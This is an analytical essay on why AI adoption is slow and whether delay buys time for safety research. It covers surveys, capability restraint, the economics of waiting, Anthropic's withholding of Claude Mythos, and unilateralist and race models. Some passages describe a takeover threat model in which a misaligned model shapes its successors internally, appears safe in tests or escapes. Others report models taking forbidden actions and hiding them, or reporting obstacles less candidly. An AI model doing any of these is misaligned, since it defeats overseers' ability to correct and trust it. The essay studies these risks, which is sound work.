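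Neither the DSIT survey nor its German counterpart listed unreliability among the reasons firms could give for not using AI. Destatis' *Reasons against the use of artificial intelligence technologies, by employment size class* (2025) has eight reasons: cost, lack of knowledge, incompatible systems, data quality, privacy, legal uncertainty, ethics and lack of usefulness. A manager who rejected AI for making too many mistakes would have had to tick "not useful" or something vaguer.

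When pollsters offer unreliability as a barrier to adopting AI, many firms choose it. In a YouGov survey of small British businesses that use software, 65% named reliability and accuracy among their top barriers to adopting AI. *AI adoption insights* (Leaver, 2026), an Australian government tracker, found that around 65% of small and medium-sized firms with no plans to adopt AI either distrusted its decisions or preferred to keep control themselves.

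| Survey | Leading answers | Could firms blame unreliability? |
|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, EU firms that considered AI but do not use it | expertise 70%; legal uncertainty 54%; data protection 53% | no |
| DSIT, UK firms, both users and non-users | no identified use 71%; skills 60%; lack of tools 48% | no |
| Leaver, Australian smaller firms not planning to adopt | distrust or wish for human control 65%; not relevant 54% | partly, as distrust |
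| YouGov, small UK firms that use software | reliability and accuracy 65%; security and privacy 51% | yes |

The bottom two rows probably overstate the effect, because a firm can name reliability as a barrier while using AI every day. In DSIT's interviews, businesses often worried about accuracy, but most said their concerns had neither prevented nor delayed their use of AI. They dealt with the problem by checking AI's output, as the agent developers did. Of the firms using AI, 84% applied at least some human input or checking to its output, and 67% applied a significant amount.

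The Eurostat percentages also cover only a small group, the 11% of EU firms with ten or more staff that had considered AI but were not using it. Another 20% were using AI, and the remaining 69% or so had never considered it. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports percentages of a wider group of firms, in which only about 10% of those with 50 or more employees cite a lack of expertise. In *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, the NC Department of Commerce reports that the most common reason for having no plans to use AI is that it is "not applicable" to the business. Errors can't directly deter a firm that has never considered AI, although more reliable AI might have given it a reason to.

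DSIT also roughly measured how long firms hesitate. Of those that had adopted AI, 71% had considered it for about a year before deploying it, and 16% for two years or more. These figures leave out firms that are still hesitating, so the true delay is longer. But adopters waited only a short time compared with the decades some new technologies have taken to spread.

Autonomous systems face more resistance than simple ones. In the DSIT survey, 32% of businesses reported significant barriers to using AI agents, compared with 18% for text generation, and only 7% of AI users had an agent. The interviews took place in early 2025, so the 7% is surely out of date. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that 66% of those firms used it only to augment people's tasks.

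### Slow adoption where mistakes are serious

In ordinary office work, then, unreliability more often leads people to supervise AI than to refuse to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that unreliability holds back rollout much more where mistakes have grave consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 cases where machine learning was used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime or that a child will be mistreated. Most used regression or other simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex methods were rare, and none of the systems used modern ones such as transformers, the models behind today's chatbots.

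Narayanan and Kapoor attribute AI's slow spread in high-stakes fields to safety concerns. It is hard to understand what a complex model has learned, so developers cannot foresee every condition in which it might fail, and testing misses some failures. Organisations in these fields know this, and regulators demand more evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to keep spreading slowly there, even if the underlying methods improve quickly.

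Their main example is a tool that Epic, a maker of hospital records software, built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool appeared accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records this predicts sepsis well, because doctors prescribe antibiotics to patients they think have it. But a warning is useful only before the doctor suspects sepsis, when there is no such prescription yet. The validation had partly measured how well the model could recognise a diagnosis that a doctor had already made. Statisticians call this leakage, because information from the future leaks into the test.

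The case shows why hospitals should be wary of complex models, but it is weaker evidence that they are, because hospitals had installed the tool before its weakness became clear. A flaw deters only buyers who know about it, and the developer's tests had hidden this one. The failure may have made hospitals more careful afterwards, which would be the restraint Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, but by then patients had been exposed to the tool.

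Hospitals have not been uniformly slow to adopt AI, either. Brookings cites research by Nong and colleagues, who found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models by 2023. Of those, only 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy and 44% for bias. So about a quarter of all US hospitals (39% of 65%) were using predictive models whose accuracy they had not evaluated. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that many of these are the simple models they describe. Brookings also gives a figure closer to their prediction. Only 17% of the hospitals that perform a certain type of scan had adopted an AI tool for it.

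AI is also widely used in finance and law, where mistakes can have serious consequences. In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, cited by Brookings, 71% of 2,900 companies around the world used AI for corporate finance to some degree in late 2024, but only 41% used it to a moderate or large degree. In the DSIT survey, 16% of businesses that used or planned to use AI included legal work among the areas they named, compared with 28% of the large businesses in that group.

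The legal profession shows why wide use of AI need not mean much delegation. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the exam tests memorised knowledge more than the skills of legal practice. Sorting requests by area of law has clear right answers, so a firm can measure how often an AI system gets it wrong. Preparing a court filing takes judgement, and good lawyers may disagree about the result. Reviewing such a draft properly could take nearly as long as writing it, as in the second row of the table on checking. A firm can therefore adopt AI for sorting long before it trusts AI with filings, and a survey would count it as a user in either case.

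### Unreliability, regulation and habit

A useful way to separate the causes is to imagine that AI systems became perfectly reliable overnight, and to ask which obstacles would remain.

Most organisational obstacles would remain even if AI were reliable. A shop that doesn't know what to use AI for still wouldn't know, and a manufacturer with incompatible software would still need to replace it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, factories gained little productivity from electric power, even though dynamos already worked. The gains came once owners had rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. On this evidence, organisational habit alone can delay the effects of a technology by decades.

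Regulation is harder to separate from unreliability, because much of it exists to guard against failures. The US Food and Drug Administration requires evidence about medical devices because devices can fail. If AI never failed, the evidence would be easy to produce and the rules would cause less delay. Legal uncertainty is similar, since questions of liability matter most when something has gone wrong. But data-protection law and rules that reserve certain work for licensed professionals would still apply to a flawless system. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* argues that regulation explains less of Europe's lag behind the United States than lobbyists suggest, and that scarce capital and skills explain more. The Eurostat answers are consistent with that, although more than half of the firms that had considered AI cited legal uncertainty.

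The effect of unreliability is easiest to see by comparing tasks within one organisation. A bank's programmers and loan officers have the same managers and general habits. If the bank lets an agent write code but not approve loans, the ease of checking code is a more likely explanation than habit. The comparison is imperfect, because lending has its own regulations and programmers tend to like new tools. But it fits interviews by Pan and colleagues, in which developers said they deliberately limited their agents' autonomy for the sake of reliability.

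No survey supports an exact division between the three causes, because firms could give several answers and the causes affect one another. The evidence fits a rough ordering, though. Missing skills and the lack of an obvious use seem to matter most for whether an ordinary firm adopts AI, while unreliability seems to matter most for how much a firm lets AI do without supervision. In medicine and other regulated fields, unreliability and regulation slow adoption together, so it is probably a mistake to attribute the delay to either one alone.

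In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. But they think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and the risks to patients.

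They agree that slowing change can give people valuable time to shape a technology's effects, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. If they are right about the cars, rollout can stay slow even after a system has become reliable enough.

If habits and institutions cause most of the delay, then fixing AI's errors will not end it, and society may have longer to adapt than the rapid progress on benchmarks implies. But Kapoor and colleagues want to reform these institutions, partly so that AI's benefits arrive sooner. They propose, for instance, looking for ways to speed up drug testing. Such reforms could shorten the delay while AI is still unreliable, unless the reformers keep the checks that catch mistakes.

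## Does slower rollout give useful time for study?

A delay in rollout makes AI safer only if someone uses the time to learn something useful before more dangerous systems arrive. Delay alone does not ensure this. A bank that puts off buying an AI agent does no research on it in the meantime, and the developer keeps building the next model.

A delay can affect the development of more capable models, their internal deployment, or their public deployment. The best arguments for delay are about development. Unreliability mostly slows public deployment, and even there it has more effect on what AI is allowed to do than on whether firms use it.

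### Why safety research needs time

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, sets out the case for buying time in the tenth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* His term capability restraint means holding back from AI that nobody yet knows how to make safe. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith treats capability as a single scale and marks two points on it for each developer:

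- the capability frontier, which is the most powerful AI the developer has built or deployed so far;
- the safety range, which is the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely.

The aim is to keep the capability frontier inside the safety range. Safety research extends the range, testing shows the developer where it ends, and capability restraint means stopping there. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with toxic slime on the walls, which requires a lamp that melts the slime, a torch to see it, and the self-control to wait until the way is clear.

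Researchers need time to study each new generation of models. Suppose they need 12 months with each one to learn how to make the next one safe. If a new generation arrives every 12 months, they keep up. If one arrives every six months, they finish only half the work each time and are two years of work behind after four generations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make the same point about companies or countries that race. Doubling the speed of development halves the time for studying models at each level of capability, so researchers know less when they reach the next level.

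More researchers could make up some of the difference. Carlsmith hopes that AI will do most of the alignment research, because qualified people are scarce and slow, but the AIs would need time too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are very pessimistic about aligning AI with present methods, want to use the delay to make people intelligent enough to solve the problem, which would take much longer. Carlsmith expects it to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains.

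A single company can restrain itself by using its lead over rivals for safety work ("burning a lead") or by stopping development. A company six months ahead can spend at most six months this way, and one that stops leaves the less careful companies to continue. Longer delays require companies or countries to slow down together.

Waiting could also mean that people die whom safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might have saved by curing diseases and preventing wars. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI (one that destroys humanity or its prospects) at about 0.1% a year. Even if superintelligence removed both risks, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks that is easy to achieve for the first few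 years, though perhaps not for decades.

Nick Bostrom's 2026 analysis, which Carlsmith discusses, counts only the interests of people alive today and supports a delay of a few years at most. The key factor in both calculations is how fast the risk falls. If the risk of catastrophe were 99% and no amount of research could lower it, waiting would only delay the same risk.

Carlsmith's argument is about developers, so cautious customers help only if they slow developers down. They might do so by spending less, which would leave developers less money to train new models. But in the surveys of businesses, even most of the firms that had withdrawn an agent were increasing their investment in AI.

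### The economics of waiting

Waiting can be worthwhile even when a technology is probably safe, if its harms would be hard to reverse. Suppose a school system is considering an AI tutor that would be worth £10 million a year for the next ten years, but there is a 20% chance that it would damage pupils' learning. If it does, it brings no benefit in its first year, after which the damage becomes obvious. In half of those cases, the schools have come to depend on the tutor so heavily that they can't drop it, and they lose £40 million in each remaining year. The schools could instead wait a year while researchers study the tutor.

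| Choice | Expected value if the schools get stuck half the time | Expected value if they can always drop the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | £44m | £80m |
| Wait a year and learn whether it is harmful | £72m | £72m |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | £40m | £72m |

If the schools might get stuck with the tutor, waiting a year to study it is worth £28 million more than adopting it now. If they can always drop it, waiting is worth £8 million less than adopting it now, because they could have learned about it by using it. If nobody studies the tutor during the year, waiting is worse than adopting now in both cases.

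Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this logic to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not have a disaster in store. If the disaster comes, the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of them can't switch back. They give the example of schools that can't remove language models after finding that they harm learning. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. When a disaster would cost more than the technology is worth, a sector should switch once

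**gain per year from switching > μ × λ × η × value lost if the sector gets stuck**

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance of getting stuck. The value lost includes all future years, with later years counting for less.

In their illustration, μ starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if it is coming, and η is 50%. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. Putting those values into the formula gives these adoption rates:

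| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors that should have switched (2.6% growth) | Sectors that should have switched (3.8% growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

A technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, for two reasons. It does more damage in a disaster because it is more capable, and more of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. But if the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement calls for faster adoption.

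The dates in the table are not a forecast for AI, partly because the 20% is a guess. Acemoglu and Lensman reached it by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They also simplify how people learn by assuming that a disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so people lose no information by keeping it out of use. They defend this by arguing that people can recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. That is plausible for disinformation, but less so for the failures of an agent like Mona, which appeared only when it ran a café. If harms show up only in use, it makes sense to start with a few sectors where mistakes do little damage, a strategy that Acemoglu and Lensman leave for future work.

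In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to let low-risk sectors adopt when they choose and make high-risk sectors wait until a set date. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that rules that apply after harm occurs, particularly liability, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability also lets people start learning from use immediately. But it deters a firm only up to the amount the firm can pay, so it is poorly suited to the disasters in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

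### Slower deployment is not slower development

The economic model assumes that a technology does no damage where nobody has adopted it. That may be false of the most capable AI, because its developer can already be using it internally. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a July 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop, argues that delaying public release could therefore make the world less safe. Its argument starts from a simplified account of how AI might take over:

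1. A company uses a new model internally for AI research, while the public has no access to it.
2. The model builds a more capable successor.
3. The company releases the successor to the public. If the successor is able to take over and wants to, it does. Otherwise the company uses it for research, and the cycle repeats.

Testing each model and blocking its release until it passes may not prevent a takeover, even if the takeover happens after a public release, because a successor's goals depend on the model that built it. If a misaligned model ran the company's AI research, it did the damage in private, before the release. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the post uses as its example, describes a model called Agent-4 that fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. One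 of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, years after the last good chance to intervene.

According to the post, people probably couldn't hold back such a system at the last step. The system might appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to block it, or escape. Rivals might steal it, and competition would add to the pressure to release something so useful.

A growing gap between private and public models would also cause problems. Voters and officials would judge AI by outdated models, and a few people inside companies would hold most of the power that the best models bring. Outside researchers would have weaker models to study and weaker assistants to help them. Giving selected partners early access would only partly solve these problems. The gap can also grow quickly. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, then a public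 model about seven months behind the internal one can handle tasks only a quarter as long.

The post therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It favors releasing models that can nearly automate AI research before the company uses them for that research. It raises concerns about laws that attach their requirements to release, including California's SB 53 and parts of the EU AI Act. Liability has a similar weakness, because internal use does no direct harm that anyone could sue over. The post's argument is tentative throughout, and its stated position is "far from confident" that such policies do more harm than good.

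Its argument is strongest if AI does most of the research on its successors. A misaligned model has less influence over its successors while people still direct the research and check the results. Even then, the objection to relying on customers' caution holds, because unreliability may delay public use more than internal use and so widen the gap between them.

### The withholding of Claude Mythos

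Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos widely 105 days before the public could use a model of its class. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, wide internal use of an early version began on 24 February 2026. Before that, the company set aside 24 hours to review the model's alignment, which it had not done for any earlier model. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that a leak revealed the model in March, and that Anthropic announced it in April but gave access only to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class, on 9 June.

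Anthropic withheld Mythos because of what the model could do, not because it was unreliable. Without human help, Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in all the major operating systems and web browsers, or at least in enough of them to alarm the company. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz contrasts this decision with OpenAI's treatment of GPT-2, the only earlier model that a developer had at first kept from the public altogether. OpenAI held GPT-2 back because it did not know what effects the model would have, and the model turned out to be harmless. GPT-2 is therefore the better example of caution about an unpredictable system.

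Mythos is still useful evidence of what a delay can achieve. Partners used the time to look for flaws in their software before attackers could, and Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic had at first considered no existing safeguards sufficient, but less than three months after the announcement it released a version that blocks hacking and sensitive questions about biology. Safety may not have been the only reason for the timing, since Fortune notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release.

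Anthropic has since kept both versions. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but that only vetted organisations can use Mythos, which lacks some of Fable's safeguards. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards make little difference to ordinary scientists doing this kind of work. When the danger lies in a few identifiable uses, a developer can restrict those uses and release the rest, but this would not work for an agent that fails unpredictably at everything.

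The delay did not reduce the dangers of internal use. In a separate risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered whether a model might tamper with the systems or decisions of an organisation that uses it, for instance by altering the results of safety research. The company judged the overall risk from misalignment very low, but higher than for earlier models. It also concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos could not yet compress two years of AI progress into one, so by its estimate the scenario in the AI Futures post had not yet happened.

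The post argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe. That is a very high bar for delay. A wave of break-ins at hospitals and banks would be worth avoiding even if it threatened nobody's survival, and a three-month delay to prepare seems reasonable.

### Misuse and rivals

The AI Futures post accepts that public release can make deliberate misuse more likely, but argues that the effect of delay changes over time. Delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, because fewer criminals and terrorists have the model. Over roughly one to five years the effect is unclear, since wide release also equips defenders and shows everyone what the models can do. The post concludes that delay is probably harmful in the long run, because the worst weapons may come from technologies that superintelligence invents,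 and a society that has adapted to AI gradually will cope better with them.

The balance also varies with the kind of attack. Defending against biological weapons is probably harder than defending against hacking. But a developer can make a model refuse dangerous biology questions without hurting defenders much, whereas software defenders need the same skills as attackers. This favours different restrictions for each danger over delaying the whole model.

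A company could also keep its public models permanently behind its internal ones, so that defenders with early access have an advantage. The post describes this as a possible strategy against misuse, but an expensive and fragile one. If the company later failed to stick to it and released a much better model, people would be less prepared than if they had seen the models improve step by step.

The post says the biggest drawback of public release is plausibly that it speeds up rivals. Competitors can use a public model in their own research or train their models on its answers (distillation). Both make dangerous AI arrive sooner and shorten the leading company's lead. This matters for Carlsmith's argument too, because a careful company can use up only the lead it still has. The post's guess is that the benefits of release are still larger, and it suggests blocking the use of public models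 for advanced AI research.

Delaying public release might also be a first step towards slowing development, by getting governments and companies used to restraint. According to the post, this is possible, but people who favour delay for that reason should say so openly. Developers have occasionally gone further and paused training after incidents (*What happened when unpredictable systems were deployed early?*).

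### Does delay store up a larger jump?

An overhang is progress that builds up during a delay and then takes effect all at once. Suppose governments stop companies from training larger models for two years, but research on algorithms continues. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Two years at that rate would bring three halvings, so the first company to resume could train as if it had eight times as many chips. People would then face several steps of progress at once. One company might also pull far ahead of the others before anyone could react.

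The same rate limits how long a pause can last. A secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. This is largely why Carlsmith thinks international limits on computing power could hold for a few years but probably not for decades.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, adds another version of the argument. If the world can delay AI only so long, it might do better to save the delay for when researchers have nearly dangerous systems to study. They could learn more from a year with an advanced model than from a year with a primitive one.

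A pause would probably slow the research that creates the overhang, because experiments need computing power and companies would have less reason to pay for them. Carlsmith expects this, though he notes that AI researchers could have the opposite effect. A pause could also end gradually. He favours standards that apply again at each new level of capability, so that a company that clears one level must still show that the next is safe. An eightfold improvement could then reach the public in stages.

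Grace also argues that time has value even when nobody has a detailed plan for it. In an extra year, some of the world's eight billion people can work on the problem, politics can change in unexpected ways, and public opinion can shift very fast, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020. She thinks the arguments about smoother progress and about saving delay for later could go either way, and she knows of no decisive analysis.

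Unreliability could create an overhang of its own. If thousands of firms refuse to let an agent work unsupervised until it is, say, 99% reliable, they may all hand over the same work within a few months of it reaching that level. Any remaining flaw would then appear in many places at once. Organisations change slowly, which would spread the handover out somewhat.

### What people can learn only from use

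Finding rare failures takes many uses. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 attempts, which a team making 2,000 a day would complete in 15 days. For a failure that happens once in a million uses, the same team would need about four years. A million customers using the system three times a day would probably encounter it on the first day.

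Other failures depend on conditions that testers don't think to create, such as the crowd of journalists that overwhelmed Vendo or the real hospital cases that Epic's sepsis tool missed. So a delay that keeps a system entirely out of use can prevent people from learning about it. But learning does not always require full public release. A café or a single hospital ward exposes an agent to real people while limiting the damage. Small trials are good at finding common failures, and poor at finding the one-in-a-million kind. (*Under what conditions is caution favoured?* returns to this problem through Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden capabilities.)

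Some failures, such as a model helping someone make a new virus, are also too severe to learn about from public use. For these, developers have to rely on tests and on evidence from milder failures, though both are imperfect.

Governments and the public also need time, as well as information about the AI they are dealing with. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that passing laws, negotiating with rival countries and changing institutions all take time, and that better AI cannot speed them up at will. They add that a race encourages secrecy, which keeps important facts out of public debate. A delay in public release gives legislators extra months, but if the company says little about its internal models, they will spend those months debating the models already released instead of the internal ones.

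### Do lessons from immature systems carry over?

Studying current AI systems is less useful if future ones behave differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that it is often hard to tell whether results from weaker models apply to stronger ones. They add that researchers expect most current alignment techniques to work only over a limited range of capability. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may stop working once the answers become too complicated for people to rate well.

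Experience in 2026 suggests that tests, at least, go out of date quickly. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored so highly on many of its most objective tests that the company could no longer learn much from them about the model's limits, and had to rely more on trends and staff impressions. Late in the evaluation, the company also discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and relying too much on its monitoring of the model's reasoning. A developer that uses a delay to perfect its current tests may therefore find that they are too easy for the next model.

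The evidence on alignment training is more mixed. The Princeton group found that newer models broke rules far less often than older ones, which suggests that developers had learned something lasting. Yet Anthropic still saw its models take clearly forbidden actions in rare cases and, even more rarely, seem to hide those actions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models kept most of their predecessor's good behaviour but reported obstacles less candidly, which matters a great deal to anyone supervising them.

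None of these comparisons shows whether the same training works equally well on a more capable model, because developers change their methods with every release. A better experiment would give identical alignment training to a series of increasingly capable models, then test them in situations the training didn't cover. If the models behaved worse as they became more capable, that would support delaying later rather than now, but if they continued to behave well, research on today's models would be worthwhile.

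Lessons about the setting an AI system works in seem more likely to last than lessons about a particular model. Anthropic made its shopkeeping agent look up prices before quoting them, and that rule did not depend on which version of Claude ran the shop. Read-only access, sandboxes and human approval for large payments don't depend on the model version either. Customers' caution may help produce these lasting lessons, because a firm that restricts an unreliable agent has to build such controls.

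Human checking may work less well as AI managers become more capable. Any barista could see that Mona's plan for the eggs was bad. A more capable manager will make fewer obvious mistakes, and its remaining mistakes may look sensible to the staff.

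## Why would some actors deploy unpredictable systems anyway?

Waiting to study an AI system does little good if somebody else deploys it in the meantime. They may do so because they misjudge the risk, because they fear losing to a rival, or because other people will bear most of the harm. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, sharing information can correct a misjudgement, but it can also make a race between rivals more dangerous.

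### Honest disagreement

Suppose five companies could each release the same AI system. All five want what is best for the world, and each makes its own estimate of the net benefit of release. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. If any company can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

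Let the true value of release be −1, so that it would do more harm than good. Each company's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A company wrongly releases the system if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If the errors of N companies are independent, then

**chance that at least one company releases the system = 1 − 0.841^N**

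This comes to 58% for five companies and 82% for ten, even though no company in the example is selfish or biased. A company that is too pessimistic can't make up for one that is too optimistic, because holding back doesn't stop the others from deploying.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a few, thinking they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

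The curse makes a group too willing to act, and almost never too cautious. If release were worth +1, all five companies would wrongly hold back only about once in 10,000 cases. Each company can therefore be more careful than it would be if it were deciding alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when the true values of projects also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, four actors do best if each goes ahead only when its estimate is above 1, rather than 0. With four companies in the example, that rule would cut the chance that at least one wrongly releases from 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time. The companies don't have to talk to each other, but each has to know roughly how many others could act, and all of them have to follow the rule.

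One objection is that people who defied the majority have often done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may simply be easier to remember than failed ones. They add that if people used to defer too much to authority, the unilateralist's curse may have helped by offsetting that deference.

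Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often solve the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI (as seen from 2016) falls into all three categories.

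By that standard, the curse applies to some AI deployments much more than to others. A hospital tool that needs a regulator's approval is like the malaria drug. A company that lets anyone download its model has no later stage to rely on, because it can't take the copies back.

### Correlated errors and shared information

Real companies' errors are correlated because the companies read the same research, hire from the same universities and run similar tests. The table shows how this changes the example. A correlation of 0.5 means half of the variation in the companies' errors comes from a mistake they all share.

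| Chance of a wrong release | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company decides alone | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| At least one of five goes ahead | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| At least one of ten goes ahead | 82% | 54% | 16% |
| Five companies average their estimates and decide together | 1.3% | 10% | 16% |

Correlated errors weaken the curse, because fewer companies differ sharply from the rest, but they also make consultation less useful. Five companies can nearly eliminate the mistake by averaging their estimates if their errors are independent, but averaging doesn't help if their errors are identical.

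Correlation leaves the average number of companies that wrongly go ahead at 0.8 out of five in every column, but makes them more likely to go ahead together. That is an improvement if one release does all the damage, as when a company publishes a dangerous model for anyone to copy. If the damage grows with every deployment, as it does with an unreliable customer-service agent, the expected harm stays the same.

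AI could make people's errors more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes how a crowd of decision-makers who consult the same three to five AI models could end up with only a handful of independent opinions. This would require the models to share mistakes and people to adopt them. There is evidence that models share mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable language models tend to make more similar errors, even after adjusting for accuracy. Five companies that ask similar models whether a release is safe may therefore learn less from comparing answers than they expect.

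Companies that can't agree on an average could vote. If their errors were independent, a majority of five companies would wrongly favour release only 3% of the time. But it is hard to decide who should get a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't undertake a project because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among the companies able to build a frontier AI model would leave out everyone who decided against building one.

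### A race in which safety costs speed

Companies may agree perfectly about the danger and still cut corners, if they are racing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build the first very powerful AI. It has four main variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's skill at building AI, a random number between 0 and μ. (The paper calls it capability, but it describes the team and not its AI.)
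- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the chance that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
- e is enmity, from 0 to 1. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The team with the highest skill minus precautions (c − s) finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0. When μ is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

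Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is x × s × e/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster, x, but the team causes that disaster only if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

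**s = μ ÷ (e × n)**

or when s reaches its maximum of 1.

The formula shows why more teams make the race more dangerous. A team with many rivals probably won't win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier, but skimping on safety improves its chances as much as it would with fewer rivals. The next table applies the model to teams with maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
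|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

The danger also rises when teams know how capable they are. A weak team then knows that it can win only by taking risks, and it occasionally does win when the other teams are also weak.

When every team's skill is public, the danger comes from close races. The team in second place will lower its safety level to as little as (1 − e) times the leader's, where e is the enmity between the teams. Below that level, it would rather lose than win. To stay ahead, the leader can set its own safety level no higher than its lead in skill divided by e. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is at its maximum of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6.

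Adding more teams can reduce the danger. If teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many competitors. With μ = 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Nobody knows how to measure μ or e, so these percentages aren't estimates for real AI companies. The model is more useful for showing what to change. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use it to study an agreement in which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and every team values those causes as much as its own profits, enmity halves. That is a lot to expect of a company, but any arrangement that makes losing less painful also reduces enmity.

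A team can also have high enmity without hating its competitors. A startup that will go bankrupt if it comes second may be no worse off in a disaster that also bankrupts it. In that case, its enmity in the model is close to 1.

### Should rivals know how far ahead they are?

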